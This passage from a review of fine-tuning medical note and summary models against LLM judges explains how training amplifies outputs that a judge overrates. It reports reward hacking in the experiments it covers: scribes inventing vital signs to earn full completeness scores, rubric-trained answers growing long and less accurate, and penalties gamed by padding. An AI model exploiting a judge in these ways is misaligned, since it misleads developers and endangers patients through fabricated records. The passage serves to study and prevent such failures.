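The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the exact solution when training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. β measures how hard training pushes towards a high score. It is the inverse of the β in the DPO formula, so a larger value here lets the model move further from the original.

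Suppose that 2% of a model's notes contain invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody measured. The judge likes complete notes and scores these one point higher than the rest. With β = 4, training multiplies their weight by e⁴, or about 54.6, and their new share is

(0.02 × 54.6) / (0.02 × 54.6 + 0.98) = 0.53.

More than half of the notes now contain invented vital signs. The share would be about 5% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 8. A developer who checked the judge on ordinary notes beforehand would have found nothing wrong with 98% of them.

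The same arithmetic helps the developer if the judge is right. If the judge scored notes with invented vital signs one point lower, their share would fall from 2% to about 0.04%. The formula also shows that this kind of training changes how often the model writes each possible note, but can't make it write a note it had no chance of writing before.

### The Abridge experiment

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) saw almost exactly this happen in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They did the work at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe. Their own scribe, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from the ACI-Bench consultations. The judge, a somewhat larger model called Qwen3-8B, gave each of nine parts of the note 0, 1 or 2 points for completeness. For one part, vital signs, the judge was instructed to check only whether the note documented them.

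In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the vital signs looked "completely normal" but gave no numbers. A model trained against this judge wrote a note that included a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings. The judge gave the note 18 out of 18, but a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, counted six invented values and twelve unsupported claims in it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues then tried to correct the judge before training the scribe. GPT-5.6 Terra graded eight notes, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared Terra's grades with the judge's and rewrote the judge's instructions wherever the two disagreed. In one version, the eight notes were ordinary output from the untrained scribe, and in the other, they chose notes likely to expose the judge's errors. They trained the scribe against each corrected judge using DPO and repeated the whole procedure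 three times. The results below are for 16 consultations kept out of training, after 128 training updates.

| Version of the scribe | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
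| Judge corrected with chosen notes | 1.0% | 0.658 | 0.852 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would have picked the version that invented vital signs in a fifth of its notes. Stopping the test after 32 updates would have been just as misleading, because both trained versions then invented vital signs in only 0.5% of notes. By 64 updates, the rate in the version corrected with ordinary notes had reached 15.1%.

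All the judge's rewritten instructions warned against unsupported claims, but those based on ordinary notes only reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs. The two sets printed in the paper suggest why that wasn't enough. Under the set based on ordinary notes, a section with a limited false claim could still score one point, while a section with no vital signs scored 0, so inventing a few readings could score higher than leaving the section blank. The set based on chosen notes removed that advantage by giving 0 to any invented set of readings.

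The size of the harm is uncertain. The 19.8% figure has a 95% interval from 4.7% to 42.2%, and much of that figure comes from one of the three runs, in which 26 of 64 notes had three or more invented readings. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the version corrected with ordinary notes did worse than the untrained scribe in every run.

Correcting the judge mainly stopped training from making the scribe worse. There is less evidence that the better version improved on the untrained scribe. The fall from 1.6% to 1.0% is a change from one note in 64 to two in 192, and the gain in quality is well within the margin of error.

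Results were slightly more hopeful in an earlier version of the experiment, which used older and larger Qwen models and had Claude Opus 4.8 both grade the notes and rewrite the instructions, with 1,600 notes scored per version. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 17.4% after correction with ordinary notes, but fell to 0.2% after correction with chosen ones. The share with any substantive fabrication fell only from 71.9% to 65.3% with chosen notes. This is probably a real improvement, although Dandapanthula and colleagues ran this experiment just once.

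No physicians graded notes in either version. In the main experiment, the model that supplied the eight grades also marked the finished notes, so a scribe could score well by writing the kind of note that model tends to grade highly. This matters most for the quality score. Physicians would probably agree with most of the counts of invented readings, because a blood pressure reading that isn't in the transcript is about as clear an error as a note can contain.

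### Finding the notes that mislead the judge

Labelling ordinary notes is a slow way to discover a rare error. If 1.6% of notes have three or more invented vital signs, eight random notes will include one only about one time in eight. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore look at where training is heading:

1. They train a trial copy of the scribe against the uncorrected judge. The copy writes far more of the notes that the judge overrates.
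2. They draw notes from this copy and keep or discard each one at random. The less likely the copy was to write a note, the better its chance of staying in.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra grades the notes that remain, and GPT-5.6 Sol uses the grades to rewrite the judge's instructions.
4. Training starts again from the original scribe, with the corrected judge.

In envelope sampling, the true reward is unknown but is assumed to lie within some distance of the judge's score. Training against each possible reward would produce a different model. For each note, the method takes the highest probability that any of these models would give it. These maxima form an envelope over all the models, and dividing them by their total gives a distribution to sample from.

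The method rests on a bound. Let *h* be the true reward and *r* the corrected judge. Compared with training on *h*, training on *r* costs at most

(β/2) × *C* × Var(*h* − *r*),

where Var(*h* − *r*) is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the notes a developer might sample for labelling. *C* is the largest factor by which any of the possible trained models could favour a note over the sampling distribution. If ordinary sampling turns up a certain kind of note once in 10,000 times and a trained model could write it half the time, *C* is at least 5,000, and the bound promises almost nothing. Sampling from the envelope makes *C* as small as possible. The assumption about distance is a weak point, since developers usually can't verify it.

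A second experiment shows how much the choice of samples can matter. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues used the formula to calculate that training with β = 4 would raise the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labelled samples of ordinary answers, but 2.1% after 256 from the envelope.

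On clinical notes, Dandapanthula and colleagues got about the same results when they skipped the second step and labelled notes straight from the trial copy. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary samples. In their simulations, the second step helped when a judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because the trial copy then produced mostly the worst kind. Developers can apply the main lesson without the mathematics by having experts read what the model writes after a trial round of training.

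### Stronger judges and one-sided rubrics

A better judge also helps, up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. They ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training then checked the judges' decisions.

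Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. These are conservative estimates of how often the judge wrongly credited new criteria, because acceptance by one panel model was enough to keep a criterion out of the count.

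The same split appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, even though the weak judge's own scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end.

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a criterion for the invented case requires a summary to say that the team stopped the apixaban because of a stomach bleed, a judge might accept a summary that mentions apixaban and a stomach bleed but doesn't say that the team stopped the drug.

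Even the strong judge did not ensure better answers. Using the rubrics, the panel models chose the trained model's answer for about 86% of the questions, but when they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answer about four times out of five. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

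The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including specific content, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The panel's instructions may have widened the gap a little, because they told the models, as most doctors would want, to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors.

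These results don't transfer directly to clinical summaries. The model answered from general medical knowledge, so the judge had no record to check each claim against. A reward based on F1 over claims also penalises unsupported statements much more heavily than these rubrics did, which may be why precision and recall rose together in the Oracle Health experiment. The warning applies more to rewards that only check whether a summary covers a list of facts. A developer worried about omissions might well choose such a reward, and could end up with long summaries that contain more false statements.

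Other groups are working on the same problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study when a model begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

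Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program then compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows while the model is really learning what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because the rubric is what the model learns to follow.

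### Penalties for false claims

A developer can add a penalty for false statements, but a model can exploit that too. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes two ways this happened or could happen with a medical model that gives advice and takes patients' histories. The simplest penalty is the share of an answer's claims that are false. If 2 of 10 claims are false, the model can halve the rate from 20% to 10% by adding ten true but trivial claims, without correcting either error. It can also write very little, which avoids the penalty but leaves out useful advice.

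To discourage padding, the Baichuan team groups claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once. It then weights each remaining claim by how closely the claim resembles a sentence in the answer, which is meant to give central claims more influence than marginal ones. The grouping should stop a model from repeating one true statement in different words. The weights may not stop other kinds of padding, because a trivial claim with a sentence to itself would closely resemble that sentence and get a high weight.

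Against excessive caution, the penalty takes full effect only once an answer is already good. The reward is

*R* = task score + λ × factuality score,

where the task score runs from 0 to 1 and the factuality score is minus the weighted share of claims that a checker refutes or can't confirm. The multiplier is

λ = σ(10 × (task score − 0.85) / 0.2),

with σ the same function as in DPO. At a task score of 0.75, λ is about 0.007, so false claims cost almost nothing. At 0.95 it is about 0.993. If a fifth of an answer's weighted claims are false, the reward is therefore about 0.75 whether the task score is 0.75 or 0.95. The model first learns to give useful answers, and then gains little from making them more elaborate unless the additions are true.

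Refuted claims fell from 4.68% without this training to 2.45% with it, and unconfirmed ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. These error rates come from a stricter version of the checker used in training, so the caveat about sharing a measure between training and testing applies again. The Baichuan team also compared the model's answers with what it appeared to know internally. They concluded that training had mostly taught it to keep to its existing knowledge, which fits the formula, since this kind of training reweights what a model could already write.

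A hospital should be careful about copying the multiplier to train a model that writes summaries. The Baichuan checker compares claims with medical sources such as clinical guidelines, so it could accept an invented endoscopy as sensible care for a patient with a stomach bleed. Checking claims against the patient's notes instead would easily fix this. A harder problem is that the multiplier puts task performance before factual accuracy, so a summary with a mediocre task score would receive almost no penalty for its fabrications, at least until training had improved the score. The gate in MedAgent-R1 gives no credit for a correct answer unless the evidence supports it, which seems better suited to a document that another doctor will rely on.

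The team also looks for answers that score highly but have hidden defects. A model proposes new criteria to catch these defects, and human experts check them before they enter the rubric. This resembles labelling notes from a trial copy, because both methods focus expert time on outputs that the current reward overrates.

### Other hospitals, note types and longer records

A hospital that buys a fine-tuned assistant needs the improvement to still hold in a new setting. The clearest positive result comes from the Oracle Health experiment, where about 70% of the gain in F1 carried over to ACI-Bench. But ACI-Bench, like the training data, consists of single consultations, and the model wrote the same kind of note for both.

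Dandapanthula and colleagues tested their scribe on new consultations from the collection they had trained it on. Repeating the experiment with older models showed that their method works with more than one scribe, but not that a scribe trained in one clinic stays reliable in another. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues found that their prediction reward also helped on two sets of hospital records, which is evidence that the method is useful in more than one place.

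A change in the source can reduce fidelity by more than training improves it. In the Thai experiment, switching from typed transcripts to speech recognition lowered precision by roughly 20 points, far more than the claim reward had changed it. A clinic with noisy rooms might therefore improve its summaries more with better microphones than with more fine-tuning.

The records of a hospital stay are longer than those of a consultation, and summarising them is also a different task. A scribe trained not to invent vital signs has not been trained to work out which of two conflicting medication notes is current. Training rewards from CARE's judge would probably also be noisier for hospital stays, because to find enough of the omissions, the judge had to flag about twice as large a share of the source as it did for consultations.

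Hospitals may also want different things from a summary, and further training at one hospital would not teach a model another's preferences. The second hospital would have to decide what it wants and test the assistant on its own notes, preferably including some from long and complicated stays.

### What training leaves to chance

Fine-tuning reliably changes how often a model does whatever the reward measures. The rewarded score rose both in experiments where the notes improved and in those where they got worse. The best-supported gains in fidelity are reductions in unsupported statements. These came when a judge could check each statement against evidence and inventing things lowered the model's overall reward. Even then, fine-tuning usually removed a third to two-thirds of the errors.

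Omissions are much less predictable because judges often miss them. According to the formula, an error the judge can't detect stays as common as before only if summaries with the error score the same as other summaries on average. Suppose that 25% of a model's summaries leave out something critical, and β is 4. If those summaries are a little tidier and the judge scores them 0.1 higher for that reason, their share rises to about 33%. If they are a little shorter and the judge scores them 0.1 lower for that reason, their share falls to about 18%. The judge misses the omissions in both cases, so a developer who doesn't count them separately won't know whether they have become more or less common.
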